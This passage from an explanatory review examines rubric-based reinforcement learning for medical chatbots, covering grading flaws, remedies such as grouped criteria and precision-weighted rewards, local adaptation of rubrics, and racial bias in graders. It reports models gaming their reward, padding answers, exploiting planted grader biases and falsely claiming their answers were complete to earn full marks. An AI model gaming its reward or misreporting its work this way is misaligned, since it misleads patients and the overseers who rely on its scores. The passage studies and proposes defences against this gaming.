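Before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases to see which changes would raise or lower the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Removing the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending an unnecessary, risky test did not lower the reward. A developer could run this check in an afternoon and learn a good deal about what training would teach the model.

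### Grouped criteria and failure clauses

The study's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation: ruling out dangerous causes, deciding what to investigate, and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its points only if the answer meets all its criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if the answer does something such as delay urgent care. The reward is

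reward = (W₁g₁ + W₂g₂ + …) / (W₁ + W₂ + …)

where W is the total weight of a group's criteria, and g is 1 if the group passes and 0 if it doesn't.

In the newborn example, one group might contain the hospital decision and three easy items, for 11 points, with the other six items in two groups of 6 points each. A model that already includes the three easy items would then gain 11 points for getting the decision right, instead of 5. But the answer that advises keeping the baby at home can still score 12/23, or 52%, from the other two groups, while an answer that completes only the first group scores 48%. Grouping reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the reward still adds up the groups.

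The results fit this picture. The researchers also tried several other changes to the reward.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Adding up points | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Adding up points, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Adding up points, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
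| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric with a moderate penalty for drift | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Adding up item scores had lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points, and ProRubric recovered 10.8 of them. A single overall score, the method that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, did equally well. The benefit therefore seems to come from no longer rewarding each item separately. ProRubric's groups are one way to do that while still recording where an answer failed.

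The study concludes that length isn't the cause, because halving the length limit barely improved appropriateness. That test is limited, since the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. But length can't explain everything, because models trained on one overall mark wrote much longer answers than those with the halved limit and still scored nearly ten points higher on appropriateness.

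The run in the table's last row adds a penalty for drifting from the original model, as GRPO often does. A strong penalty restored appropriateness mainly by preventing the model from learning. A moderate penalty, combined with ProRubric, kept nearly half of the gain in coverage and lost only 6.1 points of appropriateness. That looks like the best of these trade-offs for a medical model.

The measured fall in appropriateness depends heavily on the grader. It was 8.2 points instead of 28.1 when the grader came from the same family as the one used in training, and 19.3 when the grader was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. When judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the one trained on added points in 66% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred ProRubric to the untrained model, but GPT-5.6-luna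 usually didn't.

In the study, training on added points hurt medical answers the most. It lowered their scores on a separate measure of appropriateness by 28.9 points, compared with 11.2 in science, but raised scores by 16.0 in creative and other writing. Medical criteria often require an answer to mention something, which is easy for a model to do, while many of the science criteria required a derivation.

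### Planting a bias to see what happens

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which of a grader's quirks a model will exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this in June by planting quirks of their own. They trained Qwen3-4B on

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a particular format.

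| Training on HealthBench | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| No planted bias | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for blessings | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset. On HealthBench, it never adopted the format. It began to exploit the bonus for blessings around step 68, for certain words around step 91 and for self-praise around step 460. Features that already tended to appear in good answers spread earlier, probably because training reinforced them along with the good advice. A developer who found nothing wrong in the first 400 steps and stopped checking would have missed self-praise, the most harmful bias.

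Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that reads the training logs to find when the exploitation began. Its estimates were within 20 steps of their reference point on average, even though it wasn't told which bias they had planted. However, a bonus of 0.5 is very large, and a subtler bias might take much longer to appear in the logs.

Self-praise can also emerge without a planted bonus. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first had models imitate answers from a teacher model that could see the rubric, then trained them on science questions. One trained model was asked for a derivation and gave none, but wrote that its answer was complete, clearly labelled and at least 7,000 words long. It received full marks. Late in training, 75.2% of answers contained such language. When the researchers told the grader to ignore unsupported claims, the average score fell from 0.830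 to 0.404. The medical equivalent would be a reply containing the sentence "these are all the danger signs" without a list of them, much as Hua and colleagues' model learned to pad its answers with rare diseases.

### What OpenAI's physicians found

These checklist experiments used fairly small open models, and other models judged the answers. In June 2026, OpenAI reported results for a much more capable model, using human judges. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. A separate panel compared those replies with answers from several models, in a total of 3,500 reviews.

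The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians and the older models on accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helping with health decisions. It was also less likely to miss warning signs, ignore local health care or fail to ask for missing facts. The physicians' preference for its answers is evidence that training on scores does not inevitably ruin medical advice.

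The share of health answers with a flagged factual problem fell by 71%, which is further evidence of improvement. Part of that fall could have come from shorter answers, which make fewer claims. Suppose 1% of claims are wrong, independently of one another. An answer with 20 claims then has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. Shortening alone would lower that chance by 71% only if answers were cut to about five claims. A change that large within two months seems unlikely, so the claims probably became more accurate.

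OpenAI's models also avoid the most visible problem in the small models, which is very long answers. On HealthBench, answers from GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra average around 2,000 characters, compared with 11,700 for Qwen3-4B after training on added points. Training doesn't always make small models worse. Those that Lyu and colleagues trained on physician-revised rubrics improved on both HealthBench and a separate medical test.

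But OpenAI's comparison can't show that training for a higher score made the advice better. Researchers measure answers with rubrics based on physicians' feedback, and OpenAI doesn't say how much those rubrics contribute to the reward. GPT-5.5 Instant also benefits from general advances in OpenAI's models, so it might have given better advice than its predecessors even without a medical reward.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible. The small experiments mostly used rubrics that a machine wrote once, and nobody corrected the reward as the model learned to exploit it. OpenAI's physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers and describe new failures as they find them. This continuing review is a plausible reason OpenAI's models avoid the worst problems, though OpenAI still missed one in the GPT-4o update it later withdrew.

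### Comparing the remedies

Using a stronger grader is the best-supported way to reduce grading errors. It cut the share of new credit that was undeserved from as much as 65% to about 20%, but it did not correct for what the rubric left out.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, attack that second problem with a reward called FORK. They point out that a normal rubric score measures only recall, the share of the wanted content that an answer includes. FORK also measures precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. It combines them as

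reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β at 1, this is the F1 formula that NOHARM uses. Suppose a reply about the feverish baby has 20 sentences and a recall of 0.9, but only six sentences are necessary and correct. Its precision is 0.3 and its reward is 0.45. A five-sentence reply with four necessary and correct sentences and a recall of 0.6 earns 0.69. Repeating a point doesn't raise the reward, because sentences that address the same criterion share its credit.

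Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the standard reward and with FORK, then had GPT-5.4 compare each trained model's answers with the untrained model's, without a rubric. On HealthBench, the model trained with the standard reward won 22.1% of the time, and the one trained with FORK won 74.1%. On RubricHub's medical questions, the win rates were 10.6% and 68.0%, with similar recall. These are the largest improvements from any of the remedies. The instructions to GPT-5.4 favoured concise and accurate answers, which FORK rewards, but the FORK-trained model also beat the untrained one under other instructions.

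FORK decides whether a sentence is necessary by matching it to the rubric. This is a weakness in medicine, because a useful warning that nobody foresaw counts as padding. If no criterion mentions thermometers, advising the parent not to rely on a forehead strip lowers the reply's precision. Under the ordinary reward, the same sentence would not change the score. A developer could exempt safety warnings from the necessity test while still requiring them to be correct.

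Other remedies change the rubric. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), a model writes one answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible, and a second answer without seeing the rubric. If the second answer doesn't score at least 0.20 higher than the useless one, the system rewrites the question and the rubric. This exposes some loopholes before training starts, though others may emerge during long training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out criteria at random during training, so that a model can't rely on the same few every time.

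Developers can also change what the model learns before reinforcement learning begins. In *OPD Before RL*, the model first writes its own answers, and a teacher model that can see the rubric shows it, word by word, what to write next. On the science questions, the score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889 when the grader ignored empty claims. On HealthBench, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.673 with this method, compared with 0.607 after ordinary imitation and 0.583 with reinforcement learning alone.

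In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Qwen3-4B learned by imitation alone, without reinforcement, from answers that were each the best of six by rubric score. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its HealthBench score matched ProRubric's. Using a rubric to choose examples apparently did much less harm than using it as the reward for hundreds of training steps. But accuracy on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. Imitation can also fail. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate HealthBench's model answers, its score on the hard questions fell almost to zero.

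These results come from different models, graders and questions, so they don't establish a ranking. A sensible combination would use a strong grader, score precision as well as coverage, and not let other good advice make up for a wrong decision about urgent care. It would also limit drift and have physicians read answers throughout training.

### An experiment that would decide

A developer could train copies of one leading model on the same medical questions, each with one of four rewards: added points, grouped criteria, one overall mark, or precision combined with recall. The developer would save each copy five times during training. Physicians would then compare each saved version's answers with the original model's, without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote which answer. They would choose the answer they would rather a patient received, judge whether each answer gave the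 right advice about urgency, and identify any false statements.

If the two versions are equally good, physicians should prefer the trained one half the time. To detect a true preference of 55% with the usual standards of certainty, the developer would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 784

pairs of answers for each saved version. Four rewards and five saved versions make 15,680 pairs, or about 47,000 judgements with three physicians for each pair. Repeating every training run three times would bring the total to about 141,000, a fifth of the number of answers that OpenAI's physicians have already reviewed.

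If physicians' preference for the trained model rose along with the score under all four rewards, the failures seen in small models would probably not apply to leading ones. If it rose and then fell, the developer would learn when to stop training. If it fell only when points were added, that would confirm that adding them is the problem. If it fell under every reward, that would suggest that the criteria are missing something physicians care about.

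## How far does the right answer depend on where the patient lives?

A rubric that covers everything physicians care about in one country may still reward the wrong advice in another. Some researchers want one global standard, arguing that a drug works the same way everywhere, so when people in different places get different answers to the same question, some are probably getting worse advice. *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (2026) supports this concern, because models answered medical questions less accurately after researchers added cultural cues. Others want local standards, since a good answer in London may be useless in rural Nigeria.

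In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) call these positions consistency and adaptation. They asked 348 professionals to choose between the two. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States chose consistency. At least 75% of anthropologists in each country chose adaptation. But the survey was about whether the language of a question should affect the answer, and language doesn't reliably show where a patient lives. A message in Spanish could come from Madrid or from rural Oaxaca in Mexico.

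### What changes from place to place

- Diseases: malaria is a likely cause of a child's fever in some countries and almost impossible in others.
- Drugs and tests: one HealthBench criterion covers short, unsupervised use of clobetasol, a strong steroid for psoriasis. In Japan this drug requires a prescription, as Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*.
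- Distance: some families live too far from a hospital to wait and see.
- Cost: government hospitals in India insert contraceptive coils free of charge, but Dey, Manvi S and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, found a HealthBench criterion that expects a price in dollars and a mention of American insurance.
- Guidelines: to estimate the risk of a fracture, American doctors use a tool with about ten variables, while those in German-speaking countries use one with more than 50.
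- Language: it should affect the wording of a reply, but a model may also treat it as a clue to the person's country.

### One fever in two places

Suppose a two-year-old has had a fever with chills and vomiting since yesterday. All the numbers in this example are invented. These symptoms occur in 60% of feverish children with malaria and 20% of feverish children without it. Bayes' rule combines this with how common malaria was among feverish children to begin with. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

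odds after the symptoms = odds before × (60% / 20%)

If malaria causes 30% of such fevers locally, the odds rise from 0.43 to 1.29, a probability of 56%. Suppose a rapid blood test detects 95% of malaria cases and gives a false positive in 5% of children without malaria. A positive result then multiplies the odds by 19, and a negative result divides them by 19.

| The child | Before symptoms | After symptoms | After a positive test | After a negative test |
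|---|---|---|---|---|
| lives where malaria is common | 30% | 56% | 96% | 6% |
| has just visited such a place | 10% | 25% | 86% | 2% |
| lives where there is none and hasn't travelled | 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.06% | almost 0 |

If missing malaria is ten times as bad as an unnecessary trip for a test, then under the cost-ratio formula a child should be tested when the probability of malaria is above 9%. The first two children need a test today. The third doesn't, and a positive result would almost certainly be wrong. A reward for recommending a malaria test would therefore improve the advice in one place and worsen it in the other. If the parent doesn't mention a location, a good reply could ask for it, or tell families who live in or have recently visited a malaria area to get a test today.

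The advice for all three children came from the same rule, cost ratio and medical evidence. Someone who wants a global standard can therefore accept different advice in different places, as long as local facts explain the difference. Agreeing on costs is harder. A six-hour journey makes an unnecessary trip more expensive, which is a reason to stay at home. But a family who waits can't get help quickly if the child gets worse, which is a reason to leave early. Some advice barely changes with location. A six-week-old with a fever of 38.5°C needs to see a health professional urgently in either place.

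### HealthBench in India and Japan

HealthBench's largest theme, global health, tests whether models adapt their advice to local resources, norms and diseases (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Physicians agreed that a few global health behaviours were essential, and on these GPT-4o had a failure rate of 13.7% and the reasoning version of GPT-5 had a rate of 0.0%, according to a 2025 chart from OpenAI. The case-specific criteria are harder to meet, and some assume a particular country.

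Dey's team tested Myna Bolo, a chatbot for women in an underserved community in Mumbai, on 244 of HealthBench's questions about sexual and reproductive health. The automated grader gave it consistently low scores. When asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, the chatbot recommended low-mercury fish sold in India, such as rohu and katla, and lost points because the rubric listed fish from the American market. Two of the paper's authors judged which low scores were unfair, but they give examples rather than a count, so the study can't show how common unfair scores are.

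In Japan, Hisada and colleagues translated all 5,000 conversations by machine and graded GPT-4.1's Japanese answers against the original English criteria. The model scored 0.446, compared with 0.479 in English, and its score on global health was 0.338, compared with 0.398. One answer recommended tofu and natto to a person with diabetes and failed a criterion on protein, partly because it didn't mention foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled about 17% of the conversations and 61% of the rubrics as needing changes for Japan, but no physician checked those labels.

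*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, November 2026) adapted 79 of HealthBench's conversations with patients to Japan, with physicians checking the work, and tested 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol. In 44 cases only the rubric needed changing, so the researchers could grade the same answers with both the translated and the adapted criteria. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria they had modified, and on 25.5% of those they had adapted specifically to Japan. Regrading with identical criteria changed 7.3% of verdicts, so the grader's inconsistency explains only part of this. Geography doesn't explain all the rest, because the researchers also corrected some faults in the original rubrics.

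One case was originally written in Brazilian Portuguese by a person with chest pain. In the Japanese version, Claude Opus 5.5 told the patient to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The answer scored 0.51 with the translated rubric, which still required a Brazilian number, and 0.84 with the rubric adapted to Japan. None of the 54 answers from the 18 models met the translated criterion, while 48 met the adapted one. If one answer in a GRPO group gave the Brazilian number, training with the translated rubric would make that dangerous mistake more likely.

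Adapting the cases raised the models' average score only from 0.424 to 0.451 and barely changed their ranking. A translated rubric may therefore be good enough for choosing a model, but not for training one. Adaptation mattered more for advice on prevention and chronic disease than for advice on urgency, where average scores hardly moved.

### Tests written for China, Nigeria and other African countries

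*ClinConsensus* avoids translation because 141 physicians in China built its 2,500 cases around local practice and regulations. Of 11 models current in early 2026, GPT-5.2 met the most criteria, 52.1%, and Grok 4.1 Fast the fewest, 39.6%. Physicians' answers to 285 of the cases met 34% of the criteria, though a different set of graders marked them. Nobody graded the same answers with a rubric from another country, so these scores don't show how much it matters that the test fits local practice. The researchers say other health systems would need to validate the test again before using it.

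*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested language models' decisions about fever in Nigerian primary care. Gabriel and Olawuyi used records of 1,200 visits to 19 clinics to invent 200 patients, each with a rapid malaria test result. In July, three models had to choose whether to treat each patient at the clinic, refer them that day or refer them immediately. The counts below follow from the published rates.

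| Correct decision and the model's error | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer immediately (100 patients): not referred immediately | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| Refer that day (60): kept at the clinic | 4 | 21 | 29 |
| Refer that day (60): referred immediately | 51 | 34 | 0 |
| Treat at the clinic (40): referred | 19 | 9 | 2 |

Claude made 27 more excessive referrals than Llama 70B, but of the patients who should have gone to hospital that day, it kept 17 fewer at the clinic. If all excessive referrals count equally, Claude is better whenever keeping such a patient at the clinic is more than about 1.6 times as bad as an excessive referral. A region with few ambulances and full hospitals might set that ratio lower than a city would.

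Gabriel and Olawuyi report that a different model scored best under each of three sets of penalties for errors. Their averages for the middle set don't match their counts. The counts are the better evidence, and they would put Claude ahead of Llama 70B. Half of the invented patients were emergencies, far more than a clinic would normally see. With a more typical mix, excessive referrals would matter more. The researchers also work for the company that runs the clinics' AI platform.

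Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) collected 15,275 questions from contributors in 16 African countries for *AfriMed-QA* and tested 30 models. GPT-4o scored highest on the experts' multiple-choice questions, with 79%, about nine percentage points below its score on American exam questions. The researchers suggest local causes for the gap, including different disease patterns, the appearance of rashes on darker skin and cancer patients who seek care later. But models did better on questions that mentioned African places than on those that didn't, so some of the gap may reflect harder questions. Newer models have improved, and the *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) lists multiple-choice scores of up to 85.7%.

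### Telling the model where the patient is

The simplest design puts the patient's location in both the prompt and the rubric. *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 11,000 prompts, found that location can help a model. But models don't always use location sensibly.

Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, asked Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages about a patient with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. The model answered each version 30 times, with and without a sentence placing the patient in the United States.

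| Language of the message | Sent to the emergency room, no location | Sent to the emergency room, US location |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language. Placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo lowered the rate from 30% to 7%. Wong concludes that the model guesses the country from the language, and Wong recommends that developers state the location. Guessing can't be the whole explanation, because the rates still ranged from 40% to 97% across languages when every patient was in the United States. The study covers one model and one set of symptoms, and no clinician judged which advice was right.

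A stated location can also change answers for no good reason. In *Does Country Matter?*, Munira and Kabir (2026) asked two small open models to screen people from Bangladesh for kidney disease, changing only the country in the prompt. They started with 65 people with the disease whom both models had correctly identified when the prompt named Bangladesh, so detection could only fall. With some other countries, Qwen3 8B identified only 50 of them, and the changes didn't follow known differences in disease or health care.

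A developer could address both problems by training on pairs of messages that differ only in location. The rubric would require different advice for some pairs, such as the toddler's fever, and the same advice for others, such as the six-week-old's fever.

As with the baby's age, the reward can give the model credit for asking about a missing location when the location matters. The model should ask the toddler's parent where the family lives and has travelled, but it should first tell someone with crushing chest pain that they need an ambulance.

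### Local rubrics and local guidelines

Separate rubrics for each region allow more precise criteria but cost more. *JHealthBench-L* budgeted an hour of physicians' time and about 11,000 yen per case. At that rate, adapting all 5,000 HealthBench conversations to one country would take 5,000 hours and cost about 55 million yen. GPT-5.5 drafted the changes, and specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. Reviewers still found five criteria that looked Japanese but kept foreign assumptions, including one that named a Japanese institution that doesn't offer the service in question.

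A country may also be too large for one set of answers, since a teaching hospital in Lagos and a village clinic have different drugs and tests. Dey and colleagues suggest keeping HealthBench as a shared core and adding dated checks for each region. This would probably save much of the work, because 240 of the 1,022 criteria in the Japanese version needed no change.

Local guidelines can supply the regional criteria. *Health Information Standardisation as a basis for Learning Health Systems* (2020) describes how national bodies adapt international guidelines, which regions and hospitals then adapt further. IyawoBench combines the World Health Organization's 2025 malaria guidelines with Nigeria's 2022 treatment guidelines. A hospital's own guideline is the most likely to match the drugs it has in stock, but a public chatbot usually has no information about which hospital a person can reach.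 Mutisya's proposal to let the patient's context override a guideline would help when the recommended drug isn't available.

A local reward also can't teach facts that the model never produces. The share of Japan-specific criteria that Qwen3-8B met rose by about 17 percentage points after further training on Japanese text. Such training may need to come before reinforcement learning on a local rubric.

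### Scarcity and the standard of care

Fitting advice to scarce resources can make a lower standard of care permanent. If a rubric never mentions a treatment because local clinics lack it, a model trained on that rubric won't tell patients it exists, so they can't ask for it. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that people could use adaptation to excuse harmful answers.

One of Myna Bolo's replies shows how easily this could happen. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she cried every day, couldn't sleep and wanted medicine, perhaps herbal. The chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and a visit to a doctor. Under HealthBench's criteria, the reply should have given examples of antidepressants, such as sertraline. Dey's team defends the reply partly because these drugs require a prescription in India, but they require one in the United States too. There may be good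 reasons for a chatbot not to name drugs, but this one isn't specific to India.

The choice of penalties can also lower the standard. Gabriel and Olawuyi report that the penalties they chose for hospitals near capacity favoured Llama 3.1 8B, the model that did not immediately refer 77 of 100 emergencies. A reward with those penalties could train a model to delay urgent care.

Advice that a patient can't follow doesn't help them. *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* describes a HealthBench conversation in which a chatbot repeatedly tells a person with psoriasis to see a doctor, and the person then explains that they can't afford to go back to the clinic. Recommending another visit would nominally meet a high standard of care, but the person couldn't act on it.

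A rubric can address both concerns by giving points for naming the best treatment, naming the best step the person can take now, and explaining how to reach better care. An author who changes a criterion because of local shortages should record the reason and the date, so that someone can restore the original when supplies improve. Criteria on danger signs and factual accuracy should stay the same everywhere.

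### Testing the two approaches on patients

Bui's team found no study that tests whether consistent or locally adapted advice serves users better. A trial could randomly assign people in several countries to one of three versions of the same model. Developers would train the first two versions on a shared rubric and the third on local rubrics, and would tell only the second and third each user's location. Researchers would then phone participants, as in the Penda Health study, to find out whether those who needed care received it in time.

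To detect a rise in that share from 50% to 55%, the trial would need about 1,560 people who needed care in each group, or about 15,600 users per group if one in ten needs care. If the second version did as well as the third, developers could skip most of the work of writing local rubrics. If the third did clearly better, that work would be easier to justify. If the first did best, stating the location would be doing more harm than good, as it may have done in the kidney disease study.

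Developers also need to know which criteria should vary by location, and no existing benchmark separates these from the rest. Physicians in Nigeria, Japan and Brazil could independently mark each HealthBench criterion as universal or local and give a reason. Developers could use a criterion everywhere if the physicians agree that it is universal. If they disagree, their reasons would show whether they differ over local facts, which someone can check, or over the standard of care a patient should be able to expect.

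## Can the reward itself carry racial and social bias?

The right advice can depend on where a patient lives. Doctors have also long treated race as a biological fact when interpreting test results and choosing treatments, a practice that critics call race-based medicine. Researchers have disproved many of the claims behind it, but a reward can still lead a model to repeat them.

### One factor in a kidney equation

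Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product, and the patient's age and sex. The 2009 version of a widely used equation, CKD-EPI, had one more step:

estimate for a Black patient = estimate for anyone else × 1.159

A lower estimate means weaker kidneys. In the United States, an adult can start to gain time on the transplant waiting list when the estimate falls to 20. A white patient with an estimate of 18 qualified, but a Black patient of the same age and sex, with the same blood result, got an estimate of 18 × 1.159, or 20.9, and had to wait until their kidneys got worse.

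In 2021 two American kidney organisations recommended a version of the equation without race. *Enhancing End Stage Renal Disease Outcome Prediction* (2024) recounts critics' objections that the race factor lacked a biological basis and could perpetuate unequal care. Researchers refitted the whole equation rather than just deleting the factor. For a 60-year-old man whose 2009 estimate was 18 or 20.9, depending on his race, the 2021 version gives about 19, so he qualifies whatever his race.

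### Old answers in new answer keys

A developer can unintentionally reintroduce a race factor, most directly through an answer key. *MedCalc-Bench* (2024), a collection of medical calculations, includes a worked training answer that uses MDRD, an older kidney equation with its own race factor. In September 2026, *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) still had a prompt with instructions to use the "MDRD GFR Equation for Blacks" for Black patients, which multiplies their estimated kidney function by 1.212.

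The prompt's example is a white man of 73 with an estimate of 49.7. If he were Black, the answer would be 60.2. Doctors usually diagnose chronic kidney disease when the estimate stays below 60 for three months, so the race factor would move him from diseased to apparently healthy. A verifiable reward would give 1 to a model that applied the factor and 0 to a model that left it out.

The question names the equation, so 60.2 is the correct answer. The danger is that the model will use the same equation when someone types in a blood result and asks whether to worry. Developers can look for such questions before training. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) compares a calculation benchmark's formulas with current guidance and lists this one as replaced.

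Medical records can also reflect the old rule. *Enhancing End Stage Renal Disease Outcome Prediction* used records from 2009 to 2018 and mainly applied the 2009 equation, because doctors used it at the time to stage the disease. A model rewarded for matching those stages could learn the equation's race factor even if no reward criterion mentioned race.

Medical records also reflect unequal decisions. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) reports that Black men are 41% more likely than white women to be under-triaged in American emergency departments. These groups differ in both race and sex, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. But a model rewarded for agreeing with past triage decisions would learn to reproduce the difference, whatever its cause.

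### Graders that learned the rule

Language models learn from decades of medical text, including claims that doctors have abandoned. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Physicians checked the answers for debunked claims about race and found some in every chatbot's answers. All four described nonexistent differences in skin thickness between Black and white people, and all four made mistakes about kidney or lung function.

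The chatbots did better on well-known falsehoods. All of them denied that white people have larger brains, and GPT-4 denied a racial difference in pain threshold every time. Omiye and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have corrected some answers on sensitive subjects. If so, such training leaves in place errors too obscure for raters to recognise.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured how much race affected three language models' estimates of kidney function. They invented 20,000 patients, asked each model for estimates, and fitted the CKD-EPI formula to the answers to find the race factor each model had in effect used.

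| Source of the estimate | Factor for Black patients | An estimate of 18 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 18.1 |

GPT-4 almost reproduced the abandoned factor, and Claude exceeded it. A grader with the same bias might mark a correct, race-free estimate as too low. Gemini's result shows that models can avoid this bias, and all three models are old, so current graders may not have it.

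Newer reasoning models have shown a different problem, which is that they overrepresent Black patients in the cases they write. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 36,000 patient cases covering 18 conditions. Compared with American statistics, the typical overrepresentation of Black patients was 44% for o3-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1. Developers often use language models to invent training cases. If most invented patients with a disease are Black, a model trained on those cases can earn rewards by treating race as a clue to the diagnosis.

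*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 studies that looked for racial or ethnic bias, and ten found it.

### Who notices a biased answer

Human raters can miss the same errors. In *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) created EquityMedQA, 4,619 questions designed to draw out biased answers, and collected 17,099 ratings, mainly of answers from Med-PaLM 2. The original Med-PaLM rating scales had a single question about bias, while Pfohl's team listed six kinds, including stereotyping, failing to correct a prejudiced premise, and omitting social causes of poor health.

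On a mixture of ordinary and adversarial questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of ratings and health equity specialists in 22.0%. When the researchers compared majority verdicts, lay people reported bias more often than either group. Among lay raters, younger people reported more bias than older people, and Black participants more than white participants. A reward based on these ratings would therefore depend heavily on who was on the panel.

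Panels don't always differ this much. Across all the EquityMedQA questions, physicians reported bias at a rate of 14.1% and equity specialists at 12.6%. Higher rates aren't necessarily more accurate. Lay raters may have reported bias when they were unsure, and Pfohl and colleagues had no independent ground truth to check the ratings against.

Only one of five physicians and one of five equity specialists noticed when Med-PaLM 2 repeated the falsehood about skin thickness. Most raters also reported no bias in answers that recommended kidney calculators with a race factor, so a majority vote would have passed the answers in both cases.

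Suppose each rater has a 20% chance of catching such an error. A majority of five will catch it about 6% of the time, while a rule that rejects an answer after a single objection will catch it 67% of the time. But if each rater also objects to 5% of sound answers, the single-objection rule will reject 23% of them. It would be sensible to send an answer that draws a single objection to someone with the relevant expertise rather than subtract points automatically.

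### The same symptoms in a different patient

A patient's income, housing or sexuality can also affect a model's advice. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) gave nine models 500 invented emergency cases. Each case appeared once without a social description and 23 times with one, such as "Black", "high-income" or "unhoused". The final study, published in *Nature Medicine*, had 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

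Both versions found that models recommended scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income ones. In the preprint, differences in urgency were small, at about 3% in the two models where they were significant. Differences in mental health recommendations were much larger, with GPT-4o 73.3% more likely to recommend an assessment for unhoused patients than for the same patients without a description. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that instructions in the prompt reduced bias in only 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

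Grounding answers in medical literature didn't solve the problem either. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied a similar test to OpenEvidence, a medical service that cites guidelines. Its decisions on urgency, tests and treatment were consistent across groups, but its recommendations for mental health screening varied.

| Description of the patient | Mental health screening recommended |
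|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Transgender | 22–24% |
| Black transgender woman | 47% |
| Unhoused | 78–87% |

Some of this difference may be defensible, because mental illness is more common among people without homes. The size of the gap is harder to defend, since about four in five patients labeled as homeless get the recommendation, compared with one in eleven patients with the same symptoms and no label. An ordinary checklist may not discourage needless psychiatric referrals. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, even recommending an unnecessary and risky test didn't lower the reward.

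### Dialect in reward models

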